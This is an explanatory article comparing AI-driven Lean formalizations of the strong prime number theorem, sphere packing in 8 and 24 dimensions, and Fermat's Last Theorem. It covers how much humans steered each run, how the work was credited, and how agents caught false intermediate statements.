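- Divide by *h* and let *h* shrink to 0. The derivative of *I* at *z* is *f*(*z*).

Each line can become one or more lemmas in Lean. Poiroux did not list the statements that people added or say how many attempts the lemma took, but a mathematician could have supplied intermediate statements like these. With them, each of Gauss's tasks is a short calculation.

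Aristotle's informal reasoning system split up hard steps itself on the olympiad problems. In the Gauss project, the agent could detect that a step was too big, but Poiroux called the mathematician's role in breaking it up "critical", so someone also has to know the proof well. At the time, Jason Rute, a frequent contributor to the forum's discussions of AI, doubted that the approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem. He joked that one reason was that Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Math Inc, would have to learn the proof.

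### Misformalized lemmas and simple definitions

Because Gauss worked mainly from the bottom of the graph upwards, it could get a lemma wrong and build on it. Rute asked what would happen if the blueprint called for ½ < 1 and the agent wrote this:

```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats these numbers as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so the theorem states that 0 is less than 1. It is true and Lean accepts it, but it is useless for a proof about the real number ½.

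Poiroux replied that this had happened a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped the misformalized lemmas and sometimes used them. He added that many misformalized statements turn out to be unprovable, and then a person has to step in.

It may sound alarming that Gauss used some of them, but it does no damage to the final result. A misformalized lemma with a complete proof is still a true statement, so whatever Lean derives from it is true as well. The cost is wasted work and a confusing library. The statement that has to be right is the last one, which in simplified form looks like this:

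```
theorem StrongPNT : ∃ c > 0, (ψ - id) =O[atTop]
    fun x ↦ x * exp (-c * (log x) ^ (1/2 : ℝ)) := by
  sorry
```

Here `ψ - id` is the error, ψ(*x*) − *x*, and `=O[atTop]` means "at most a constant times the following, once *x* is large". The `ℝ` marks 1/2 as a real number. Without it, Lean would round 1/2 down to 0. Since (log *x*)⁰ is 1, the bound on the error would then be only a constant times *x*, which is weaker than even the weak version. The kernel would still accept a proof of this weaker statement.

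Math Inc's staff manually checked the Lean statements that Poiroux called critical. Outsiders can check the final statement without much trouble, because it uses only one definition from outside Mathlib, and that definition depends only on definitions in Mathlib, as Rute (2025) pointed out in *Checking large AI generated projects*.

The rest of the project has few definitions too. Rute counted about 30 among the 1,100 items, or roughly 3%, all of them basic and some trivial. Filippo Nuccio, another forum member, searched the code for `structure` and `class`, the Lean keywords for bundling data and properties into a new concept, and found neither. He thought a human team would have introduced such concepts to organize a project of this size.

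Rute suspected that Math Inc had picked a theorem that could rely on existing definitions, and he saw the lack of new ones as a limitation of the method. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, a software engineer, thought Gauss would have built abstractions if someone had told it to. The project can't settle this because Gauss never had to design a difficult definition. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, was unsure how well such systems would handle definitions, but said he would be "elated" if Math Inc formalized the theorem before he did.

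### Did Gauss work for weeks or for hours?

The announcement that gave the three-week figure also described Gauss as able to work "autonomously for hours". Only the quoted phrase is about unattended work, and it describes Gauss in general rather than its work on this project.

The three weeks cannot have been one unattended stretch, because people revised the blueprint along the way. Poiroux's answers leave out how often they did so. Some of the thousands of agents may have worked for a long time on one part of the graph while people fixed another. But under the rule that any human message to any agent ends the stretch, the project's longest stretch may have been quite short. The best available estimate of its length is the company's own "hours".

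It is also unclear whether the three weeks include writing the first version of the blueprint. A text that covers most of 1,100 theorems and definitions is a lot to write, even with a language model drafting some of the proofs. The number of people who worked on it is unclear too. Poiroux later told Scientific American that "we were a very small team" when explaining why Math Inc had set aside its early work on sphere packing that autumn.

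The number of agents reveals little without their running time, and when a forum member asked about the cost, nobody replied with a figure.

### The comparison with 18 months

Math Inc set its three weeks against the roughly 18 months that the volunteers had spent. In a seminar abstract that month, Lichtman and Han (2025), in *Gauss*, described the result as completing a challenge that Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024. The strong version was indeed one of the volunteers' aims, and the page of their project, *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*, still lists it as an objective. But they spent little of the 18 months working on it:

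- On 31 January 2024 the project began, and on 8 April the volunteers had the weak version, after 68 days.
- On 29 April Kontorovich set the strong version aside as "too much of a detour" from the larger goal, a more general result called the Chebotarev density theorem.
- In September, Kontorovich (2024), in *restarting progress*, apologized for a "long delay", although he and a colleague had continued to work on bounds for ζ over the summer.
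- In June 2025 a workshop at the Simons Foundation finished most of what remained of the medium version.
- In July, with the medium version nearly complete, Kontorovich proposed in the thread *Things to work on* (Irving, 2025) that they pause, clean up the code and move it into Mathlib in small pieces.

Rute objected that the volunteers were not Lean experts and that learning was a large part of their project. He thought earlier formalizations of the prime number theorem in other proof assistants had probably taken less time. He also distinguished rushing to a proof from taking the time to write code that others can maintain, and he worried about what would happen if the mainstream press picked up the comparison. A magazine did pick it up, in an article that nymnympseudonym reposted on the discussion site Lemmy. According to the article, progress on the strong version "had slowed" by July,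 and Gauss then finished the task in three weeks. The article omits that the volunteers had just completed the medium version and were planning to tidy it up.

A better comparison is *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term* (2024), in which Shuhao Song and Bowen Yao formalized the strong version in Isabelle, an older proof assistant, more than a year before Gauss did it in Lean. They also gave an explicit value for the constant, *c* = 1/3653. Kontorovich notes in his slides that, according to their paper, the formalization took one month.

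| | Volunteers | Song and Yao | Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Weak, then medium | Strong, with explicit *c* | Strong |
| Proof assistant | Lean | Isabelle | Lean |
| Calendar time | 68 days for weak, about 18 months in all | About one month | Three weeks |
| Starting point | Mathlib | A much larger complex-analysis library | Mathlib and the volunteers' code |
| Length | | About 5,000 lines | About 25,000 lines |

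Two people working in Isabelle thus took only slightly longer than Math Inc did with thousands of agents. They had an advantage because their library already contained complex analysis that Gauss had to formalize. But Gauss started with the volunteers' code for the last step. The difference in code length has several causes, including repetition. David Renshaw ran a program that looks for existing lemmas that could finish a proof early. It found one lemma in the Gauss code that duplicated another and one that followed immediately from a more general result.

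The day after the announcement, Kontorovich called Gauss's result "a great achievement" on the forum but added that there were "many caveats". He promised to explain them in a few days, but did not do so in that thread. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025), an essay from the same month, argued that formal libraries grow more slowly than mathematics itself and will never catch up without automation.

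In the *Merging with Morph* thread, Tao called the planned merger of the two projects an accidental test of how to import one formalization into another when their styles differ too much for direct copying. The volunteers had declared only one goal, to formalize versions of the theorem, and Gauss had met it. But Tao thought they also had unstated goals about how the formalization should be organized and how people should produce it. He expected proofs that people had written or reorganized, at least at the higher levels, to be a better starting point for later generalizations such as Chebotarev's theorem. He was happy to leave routine technical lemmas to AI.

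The volunteers then began to formalize the strong version again, in code they hoped to maintain. On 2 October 2025 Radziwill offered to formalize the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, and by 6 October he had submitted a proof that followed the blueprint. A week later he had a tighter bound on the derivative, which on a disk of half the radius is 12*M*/*R* instead of the blueprint's 128*M*/*R*.

One skilled volunteer, working from a detailed plan, had therefore finished the "rate-limiting step" in about four days. It had gone undone for months largely because nobody had taken it on, so the 18 months are a poor measure of how long people would have needed. But Borel–Carathéodory was only the first piece. In January 2026, the volunteers were still asking one another who was working on the next lemmas, nearly four months after Gauss had finished all of them.

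## How much did Gauss do alone in the sphere packing proofs?

Math Inc built a more powerful version of Gauss and used it to finish another group's formalization of the theorem that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal in 2022. The theorem gives the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. According to Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, Gauss took five days to prove everything that was still missing, then formalized the 24-dimensional version in two weeks, "using only the original paper as input".

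In dimension 8, Gauss started from plans and code that other people had developed over nearly two years. In dimension 24, it had less to build on, though probably more than that suggests.

### Spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions

In three dimensions, no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of the space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. In eight dimensions, a point is a list of eight numbers, and the best arrangement centres the spheres on the points of the E8 lattice. These are the points whose coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is in the lattice, but (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is not, because its coordinates add up to 1. The nearest centres are √2 apart, so spheres of radius √2/2 just touch. They fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

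Viazovska proved in 2016 that no arrangement is denser. Within days, she and four colleagues used similar techniques to prove the same for the Leech lattice in 24 dimensions, where the spheres fill about 0.2% of the space.

### The Cohn–Elkies bound and the "magic" function

Nobody can compare E8 with every other arrangement one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, a paper that the project's leaders wrote with Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc, outline how the proof gets round this. It uses a result that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Take a smooth function *f* that is not zero everywhere and dies away quickly far from the origin, and suppose that:

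- *f* is 0 or less at every point whose distance from the origin is at least 1.
- The Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves, is never negative.

Then no packing has a density above *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) times the volume of a ball of radius ½.

The argument is short when the centres form a lattice. Scale the packing so that the centres are at least 1 apart, and let *N* be the number of centres per unit volume.

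- By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of *f* over the lattice equals *N* times the sum of *f̂* over a related lattice, the dual.
- Every term on the left except *f*(0) is 0 or less, so the left side is at most *f*(0).
- No term on the right is negative, so the right side is at least *N* · *f̂*(0).
- Therefore *N* is at most *f*(0)/*f̂*(0). Multiplying by the volume of one ball turns this into a bound on the density.

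Most functions give a bound that is too high. To get the density of E8 exactly, the second and third steps must hold with equality. Because E8 is its own dual, this means both *f* and *f̂* have to be 0 at every lattice point except the origin. Viazovska found such a function, the "magic" function *g*.

She built *g* from two pieces, *a* and *b*. At distances *r* of √2 or more, each piece has a factor sin²(π*r*²/2), which is 0 whenever *r*² is an even number, as it is at every point of E8. The Fourier transform leaves *a* unchanged and turns *b* into −*b*, so the transform of *g* is the same combination with the sign of *b* flipped. The two Cohn–Elkies conditions then reduce to a pair of inequalities between modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex number.

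### The gap in the Lean proof

By January 2026 the team had defined *a* and *b* in Lean, but had no formal proof of how they behave under the Fourier transform. On paper the proof takes a few lines. Both functions are sums of integrals along paths in the upper half of the complex plane, including one from −1 to *i* and one from 1 to *i*. Taking the Fourier transform amounts to replacing *z* by −1/*z*. This sends −1 to 1 and leaves *i* where it is, so the first integral turns into the second.

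The new path has the wrong shape. The team had defined the first path as two straight segments, from −1 up to −1 + *i* and then across to *i*, because Mathlib already had a theorem about integrals around rectangles. Replacing *z* by −1/*z* bends these segments into two arcs that run from 1 through (1 + *i*)/2 to *i*. The second path in the definition also goes from 1 to *i*, but through 1 + *i*.

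On paper, a mathematician can cite Cauchy's theorem to show that the two integrals are equal, because one path can be deformed into the other without crossing a singularity. In Lean, the proof has to show that this is true for these particular paths. Both paths also start on the real line, where the modular forms are not defined. The argument still works because the integrand shrinks to 0 as a path approaches the real line vertically, but that needs a proof too.

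### What the team had built

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, began the project in early 2024. The maintainers tell its history in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, a blog post. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself, and others later revised it heavily. By the time of the five-day run, the repository held about 20,000 lines of Lean. The main theorem was already in it, in this form:

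```
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
  SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := by
  sorry
```

This is easy to read only because people had defined the terms. A `SpherePacking` is a set of centres together with a positive minimum distance between them, called the separation. Each ball's radius is half the separation. Without the half, the balls could overlap and the theorem would no longer be about packing. The density is the share of a large ball that the packing fills, in the limit as the large ball grows, and the constant is the highest density of any packing.

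The team had also made some difficult choices about the mathematics. The proof depends on how many independent modular forms of a given kind exist. Loeffler (2026) explains in *Formalizing modular forms* that the usual textbook proof of this number integrates around the edge of a region with corners, which is very hard to formalize. He and Christopher Birkbeck avoided such integrals. Following a suggestion by Alex Kontorovich, they first showed that there are no nonzero forms of negative weight (the weight is a number that describes a form's symmetry). Multiplying by one special form raises the weight by 12, which gives a way to work up from lower weights to higher ones.

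Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had found a new, more algebraic proof of the two inequalities. The team adopted it because it looked easier to formalize than Viazovska's, and a line count doesn't measure this groundwork.

AI systems also contributed to the groundwork. In late 2025 the maintainers accepted code from Aristotle and the earlier version of Gauss, and Cameron Freer, who had written a set of Lean skills for Claude, submitted 36 contributions in a few weeks. Hariharan and colleagues state that people wrote all the code shown in their account of the mathematics, including the definitions and the main statement. Some of the rest of the 20,000 lines probably came from AI systems.

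### What Gauss added in five days

Gauss expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to about 80,000, with no `sorry` left. Compression then cut the code to 60,000 lines.

The new code closed the gap in the Fourier argument. For the paths that touch the real line, Gauss used the Poincaré lemma, which gives an antiderivative of the integrand on a suitable region without holes. The integral then depends only on the path's endpoints. In the prime number project, people had to break a similar step into smaller ones for Gauss.

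Gauss also proved that certain spaces of modular forms are finite-dimensional, a general result that the theorem didn't need. Loeffler had worked out a method for this and formalized only part of it. The blueprint already mentioned the result as a natural corollary, so Gauss may have been following the plan rather than taking initiative.

It is hard to tell how much people steered the run. In the prime number project, they revised the blueprint whenever Gauss got stuck. Poiroux's recollection of this run in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* suggests little intervention, but it is not a log. He said Math Inc had taken the eight-dimensional proof as a test and "suddenly, the system output the entire formalized proof". Neither the company's announcement nor the joint paper gives the number of agents, the tokens used or the messages that staff sent.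 The longest unattended stretch could have been anything up to the full five days.

Math Inc reports that the sphere packing team expected dimension 8 to take six more months with existing tools. That estimate is a fairer baseline for Gauss than the two years since the project began, because it covers only the work that Gauss did. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of three, Gauss still saved a lot of calendar time.

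Gauss completed all the remaining steps, including one that had held up the whole argument, but people had chosen the result to formalize, written the statement and planned the proof. Some later descriptions understate what Gauss did. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, for example, credits it with "helping to complete certain intermediate steps".

### Did Gauss need only the paper for dimension 24?

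"We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux told Scientific American about the 24-dimensional proof. Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, describes it differently in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), writing that this result "builds on the 8-dimensional result" and that Gauss verified it "without additional input from the team".

Both can be right if the paper was the only new document that people supplied. Much of the dimension 8 code works in any dimension. The definition of `SpherePacking` takes the dimension as an input, so the same code describes packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. The Cohn–Elkies bound holds in every dimension, and the basic theory of modular forms doesn't depend on the dimension. Math Inc also treats the second proof as an extension of the first, reporting that the formalization grew from 70,000 lines to about 200,000.

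Formalizing a paper with all this in place is a much smaller job than formalizing it with only Mathlib. Gauss had also just finished a proof with the same structure, including the awkward contour argument. The new proof still needed the Leech lattice, a different magic function and a new set of inequalities.

The company also says that Gauss searched the literature on its own when needed. So "only the paper" describes what people gave Gauss, which may have read more. The blueprint for dimension 8 was on the public web, and so were Lee's proof and the master's thesis in which Hariharan explained his choices for the magic function. Math Inc's announcement doesn't list what the searches found.

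Even with those qualifications, dimension 24 is the stronger evidence of autonomy. People had already cut the dimension 8 proof into small statements, but nobody mentions a blueprint for dimension 24, so Gauss apparently had to come up with the lemmas itself. Math Inc had not been sure it could manage dimension 24 without help. At a meeting on 30 January 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, told Hariharan, "We need your help with the 24-dimensional case." According to the Lean community post, Gauss then produced the proof while the team was still checking the code for dimension 8.

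The length of the dimension 24 run is less certain than that of the first. The announcement gives two weeks, which fits its total of three weeks for both proofs. Jared Lichtman (2026), who works for Math Inc, writes in the talk abstract *Scaling up autoformalization* that dimension 24 followed "in the subsequent week". Both figures therefore come from the company. One guess is that the shorter figure leaves out the time Gauss spent tidying the code.

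### Why the line counts differ

| Source | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | 20,000 before the run, 80,000 after, 60,000 once compressed | | |
| Math Inc | 70,000 | About 130,000, by subtraction | About 200,000, down from a peak of 500,000 |
| Poiroux, in Scientific American | | About 120,000 | |
| Loeffler | 200,000, later cut to 50,000 | | |

Most of these figures are consistent with each other. The company's 70,000 falls between the joint paper's 80,000 and 60,000, so it could be a count from partway through the compression. Adding Poiroux's 120,000 to the 70,000 gives 190,000, close to the company's total. Loeffler's 200,000 for dimension 8 alone does not fit. It matches the total for both proofs, so he may have mistakenly given that total for dimension 8. None of the sources explains the differences.

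Line counts are a poor measure of how much was proved. The code peaked at 500,000 lines, and Math Inc says that Gauss itself later reduced it to about 200,000. The theorems were the same before and after the reduction.

### Two months of silence

The sphere packing team had welcomed AI companies. Hariharan opened the project to the public on 13 June 2025, with links to the blueprint and the repository (*Announcements*, 2025). Harmonic contacted the team that autumn, followed by Math Inc. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) describes Math Inc's first approach as an offer to collaborate and Hariharan as enthusiastic about it. At an early meeting, the team learned that Gauss had already filled 30 `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months. Math Inc submitted some of these results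 to the project, kept others back, and then stopped writing to the team.

More than two months later, on 29 January, Han emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee the next day. When Han asked for help with dimension 24, Hariharan replied that they should perhaps finish dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had finished it.

That is the maintainers' account. The Nepali news site Onlinekhabar, in *एआईले गणितज्ञहरूको दुई वर्षको मेहनत पाँच दिनमै ‘स्कुप’ गरिदियो* (2026), reports that a colleague tipped off Viazovska, that she emailed Hariharan, and that he ran to his adviser's office in tears. She later joked that they had been "Gaussed". The two accounts differ on whether the team heard from the company or through a leak, but in both the proof was already complete when they found out.

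Poiroux explained that Math Inc's small team had put the project aside to improve Gauss. He said the company had not fully considered the consequences "in the excitement", and he accepted that outsiders might think it had hidden its progress on purpose. Avigad, however, writes that the company "went dark" and chose to work in secret to get a splashy result. He calls this a "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrows from Matt Ballard.

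Poiroux's explanation is convincing for November and December, when Math Inc had put the project aside and had little to report. It is less convincing for the moment when the company picked the project up again as a test, because it could have said so in a short email. The surprise also caused problems for Hariharan and his colleagues, who had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization.

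The team worried most about what the company would do next. According to Avigad, they feared it would present the result as a success for AI alone, even though people, most of them early in their careers, had done the groundwork. They also feared it would declare the project finished, which would remove the incentive to turn the code into a usable library.

The team and Math Inc agreed on a joint announcement. On its page, the company says that it "helped" to verify the result, names the project's leaders and credits them with the blueprint and the code that Gauss started from. Poiroux then wrote the paper with them, and Math Inc has continued to work with the team to clean up the code. Judging by the headline of the Carnegie Mellon article, that work was still going on in September.

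### Oversight by the company, consent from the team

Math Inc operated Gauss. Its staff chose the target, started the run and could presumably have stopped it at any time. The sphere packing team owned the project: its members had planned it and decided what went into it. The two groups had different kinds of control, and readers can infer little about one from a description of the other. The team would have been just as surprised if engineers had watched every minute of the five days.

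According to the README of the Sphere Packing in Lean project, a reviewer has to approve every contribution. This rule covers only what enters the shared repository, so Math Inc could take the public blueprint and code and finish the proof in private without needing the team's approval until it wanted to merge the result.

In a talk at a conference in Bologna in December 2025, Hariharan and Viazovska openly asked AI companies to take part. They had in mind contributions that people could discuss and revise, like Math Inc's in November. So the team had agreed to AI help in general, but not to this use of it. People made the decision to go ahead without asking, and nothing in either side's account suggests that Gauss had any part in it.

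The team's own oversight began after the run. They reviewed the code in a private repository and checked that Gauss had not altered any definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that there were no obvious tricks with Lean itself. David Renshaw made further checks by hand and ran lean4checker, which rechecks compiled proofs with Lean's kernel.

Some weeks before the five-day run became known, the team had designed a test for the Bologna conference that it would control from the start. It planned to run several companies' systems itself on three tasks from the project, giving each system the informal proofs, the repository, Mathlib and a time limit set in advance. The results would have included what each system received and how long it worked, the details that are missing for Gauss. But the test required companies to give the team direct access to their models. Only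 one was willing and able to do so, and the team postponed the test.

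## How did Claude formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and who steered it?

On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working "largely autonomously" for eleven days. The theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof around 1637. Andrew Wiles published the first correct one in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap in an earlier version.

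Math Inc published little about what its staff did while Gauss was running. Anthropic published more about the Fermat run in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the eleven days with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The timeline is still the developer's own account. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematical claims in them.

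According to the timeline, people "wrote no mathematics" and no Lean except a one-line statement of the theorem. Whether that is fair depends on what Claude started with and what the few messages it received during the run were about.

### The proof Claude followed

The argument starts by supposing that the theorem has a counterexample, *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ, for some prime *p* of at least 5 (the exponents 3 and 4 have much older proofs). These numbers define the Frey curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ). It is an elliptic curve, which means that two of its points can be added to get a third. The aim is to show that the Frey curve would have to match a modular form that does not exist.

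- **Mazur.** Some points on the curve give zero when added to themselves *p* times. There are *p*² of them, and the symmetries of the algebraic numbers shuffle them. Work by Barry Mazur shows that no smaller group of *p* points stays together under this shuffling.
- **Langlands–Tunnell.** If the prime is 3 instead of *p*, the corresponding points come from a modular form, provided they pass the same test. If they fail it, a trick of Wiles's called the 3–5 switch uses the prime 5 to get round the problem.
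- **Modularity lifting.** Wiles and Richard Taylor extended the match from those few points to the whole curve.
- **Ribet.** Kenneth Ribet showed that one can then replace the modular form with a simpler one, of level 2. No forms of the required kind exist at level 2, so the solution cannot exist either.

Claude followed a 1995 exposition of this argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, which is about 150 pages long. Claude proved the big named theorems only in the special cases the argument needs. Even so, Mathlib lacked most of the underlying theory, including the Jacobians of modular curves and the Galois representations that come from modular forms.

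### The failed attempts

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, set out to test whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. Anthropic says that a number of attempts failed before the eleven-day run. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab involved, adds that the agents duplicated work.

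These failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate. Seven percent of 10.5 million lines is about 735,000, more than three times the combined length of Gauss's two sphere packing proofs. Neither Anthropic nor the Columbia lab says how many attempts there were or how long they lasted. The eleven days cover only the attempt that worked, as do the two weeks of the Poincaré project.

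For the successful run, the team changed the software around the model, using a new harness built on Claude Code and Prove2Me, the collaboration platform that Peng's group had developed.

### How Prove2Me works

Chen and colleagues, who built Prove2Me, explain why it doesn't work to divide a formalization by having many agents fill in `sorry`s in the same set of files. When an agent changes one file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it. Agents editing the same files also interfere with each other's work.

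Prove2Me instead gives each theorem its own card. A card contains the statement in Lean, a description in ordinary language and a list of the definitions it needs. The proof is a separate file. The card for the final theorem would look roughly like this:

```
theorem fermat_last_theorem (x y z n : ℕ)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  sorry
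```

An agent can prove a card outright, or it can submit a proof that imports other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Here is how such a proof might start, with invented names:

```
import Theorems.Thm_frey_irreducible
import Theorems.Thm_frey_modular
import Theorems.Thm_frey_not_modular
```

The rest of the file would assume that a solution exists, build its Frey curve and derive a contradiction from the three imported theorems. Lean can check this using only the statements of those theorems. Once it accepts the file, agents can work on these three "children" separately, without downloading or compiling the parent. When agents have proved all three, the platform automatically marks the parent as proved. Each child can have children of its own, and so on down to statements that an agent can prove directly.

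This gives the project a memory that doesn't depend on any agent's own. An agent that has forgotten everything can look at the graph and pick an open card. It can also search the plain-language descriptions for a result it needs, which the platform instructs agents to do before posting a new statement. Nobody can edit a posted card, so proofs that rely on it stay valid. To correct a statement, an agent has to post a new card. One agent's note on Day 9 mentions "P2 v6", which suggests that some statements went through several versions.

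On Prove2Me, a person normally has to confirm the goal, the definitions it uses and the main intermediate statements, one by one. In the Fermat run, according to Anthropic, people supplied only the goal, and the agents wrote and checked everything else. This was less risky than it would be for most research theorems, because the final statement uses nothing more complicated than powers of whole numbers. A bad definition of "modular" further down could ruin a proof but could not change the theorem's meaning. By contrast, the statement about E8 needs a correct definition of density, and the error in the plasma theorem concerned the meaning of "smooth".

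The platform clearly addresses the problems that Anthropic describes, but how much it contributed to the success is uncertain. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* treats the project as an experiment in which the agents and the model stayed the same and only the platform changed, but Anthropic never says that the failed attempts used the same model. The last attempt also started with several hundred thousand lines of usable Lean from the failed ones. The Columbia lab's view that the platform "made it possible" may be right, but the lab built the platform and so isn't an independent source.

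### From 7 to 17 August

The team launched the run in the early hours of 7 August, US Eastern time. The platform marked the theorem proved at 10:00:57 pm on 17 August, about 260 hours later. In between, Anthropic lists these milestones:

| Day | What the agents had proved |
|---|---|
| 1 (7 August) | The existence of special primes that modularity lifting needs |
| 2 | One case of Mazur's theorem and the 3–5 switch; about 2,100 theorems in all |
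| 5 | The part of Mazur's work that the Frey curve needs |
| 6 | More than 10,000 theorems in all |
| 8 | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| 9 | Sixteen steps linking modular forms to elliptic curves, all waiting on one open result |
| 11 (17 August) | Langlands–Tunnell at 11:05 am; modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem at about 10 pm |

The order of completion has little to do with the order of the argument, because agents could prove cards in any order and worked on every part of the proof from the start. They had proved pieces of Ribet's theorem and of the modularity lifting step earlier, but both still depended on an open card lower in the graph. When Lean accepted the last open card, the "proved" marks spread up through the graph within seconds, which is why so many results were completed in the last minute.

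The agents proved theorems faster as the run went on, from about 2,100 in the first two days to well over 3,000 a day in the second half. On Day 7 the running total briefly fell because the agents had changed the dependencies between theorems, and the final theorem no longer depended on some they had already proved.

At 10:25 pm on the last evening, a team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me checks each card separately, so the team had not yet compiled the whole proof in one Lean build. They did that over the next two days.

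### How much work is one theorem?

The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, in about 13 million lines. Anthropic puts the output at about six billion tokens. Dividing by the number of theorems gives:

| | Total | Per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 203,000 |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 440 |
| Lines without generated boilerplate | About 10.5 million | About 356 |
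| Helper lemmas inside the proof files | About 533,000 | About 18 |

The count of 29,511 theorems is hard to compare with other projects because each "theorem" here is a card whose proof file often has its own lemmas. Gauss's formalization of the strong prime number theorem had about 23 lines for each of its 1,100 theorems and definitions, while the Fermat proof has 440 for each theorem. If helper lemmas are counted too, the Fermat proof also has about 23 lines per item. By that measure it is roughly 500 times the size of Gauss's project, although some of that is repetition.

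The agents generated six billion tokens for 13 million lines of Lean, or about 460 tokens per line. A line of Lean is rarely more than a few dozen tokens long, so most of the output must have been reasoning, failed attempts, reviews and messages between agents.

The number of agents, which Anthropic gives as "dozens", is harder to explain. Fifty agents working non-stop for 260 hours would each have had to produce about 460,000 tokens an hour, around three times the rate implied by OpenAI's figures for its Navier–Stokes run. The model may have been faster, or each agent may have started helpers that Anthropic didn't count.

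### How the agents caught false statements

As in Gauss's prime number project, a faulty intermediate statement can waste work but cannot undermine the final theorem. An agent can import a false card into a proof of its parent, and Lean will accept that proof. The branch then looks nearly finished but depends on a statement nobody can prove. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it.

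Some reviews involved careful calculation. On Day 2, an agent checked a card that listed all the rational points on the curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ + *x*² − 9*x* − 15. For the point (5, 9), the left side is 81 + 9 = 90 and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, so the point is on the curve. The agent also checked (5, −10). The hard part is showing that the curve has no other rational points apart from the point at infinity, and for that the agent relied on what it remembered of published work by John Cremona. A review like this can catch a mistake, but the card's claim still needs a proof.

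On the morning of Day 9 an agent found that a statement labelled K1 was false as written. The agents corrected it, and in less than three hours they had proved the whole branch that contained it.

Some false statements got through a first review. Anthropic describes two cases from the last day. In the morning, an agent reported that a lemma it had approved was false. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first agent had only argued about in general terms. No proof had used the lemma yet.

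The second case came about an hour and a half before the end. A reviewer had passed a lemma, reasoning that if two maps agree after multiplication by *r*, they must be the same map. That doesn't always follow. On a clock, for example, doubling 3 gives 6, and doubling 9 gives 18, which is also 6. Points on elliptic curves can behave the same way. Another agent objected, and the reviewer rechecked its argument, admitted the mistake and decided to post a correction.

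At 5:51 that afternoon, an agent had almost made the same mistake in its own work, but noticed and rearranged the argument to avoid it. The excerpts don't identify the agents, so this may or may not have been the one that slipped up. Either way, the model could recognize the error in one context and still let it through in another. That is a reason to be wary of reviews in which every reviewer runs on the same model, although here another copy of the model did catch the error.

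Anthropic says reviewers caught "several" false statements early, but it doesn't give the number of reviews, rejections or missed mistakes. Claude's selection of excerpts may also favour episodes that ended well. A false statement that reviewers missed could never have been proved, so the published totals would not include it.

### How far off were the time estimates?

The agents labelled open parts of the proof with the time they expected to need. Some of these labels were wildly wrong:

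| Part of the proof | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of Mazur's argument, on Day 5 | "1–3 weeks" in the morning, "days to ≈a week" at about 3:30 pm | Proved at about 9:40 pm that day |
| A step in Langlands–Tunnell, on Day 10 | Weeks | Proved in 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Ribet's level lowering | Months | Proved by Day 11 |
| A lemma about the primes dividing a curve's discriminant | Days | Another agent found that its proof needed Ribet's level lowering |

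Even the low end of the morning estimate for Mazur's argument was at least ten times too long. The estimate for the Langlands–Tunnell step was more than a hundred times too long. The agent explained that a proof it had written on the Friday already contained most of the hard part of that step "in disguise".

The estimates may reflect how long such work takes people, since most writing about mathematics describes human work. They may also have been for one agent working alone. But the agents could also be too optimistic, as the lemma in the last row shows. Anyone who had used the labels to decide whether to continue the run would have been badly misled. On Day 4, for example, a plan rated Ribet's theorem at months, which would have seemed a reason to give up.

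### Did people write no mathematics?

Anthropic's two accounts mention the following human contributions:

| When | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Before | Peng chooses the target |
| Before | The team tries other setups, then switches to Prove2Me |
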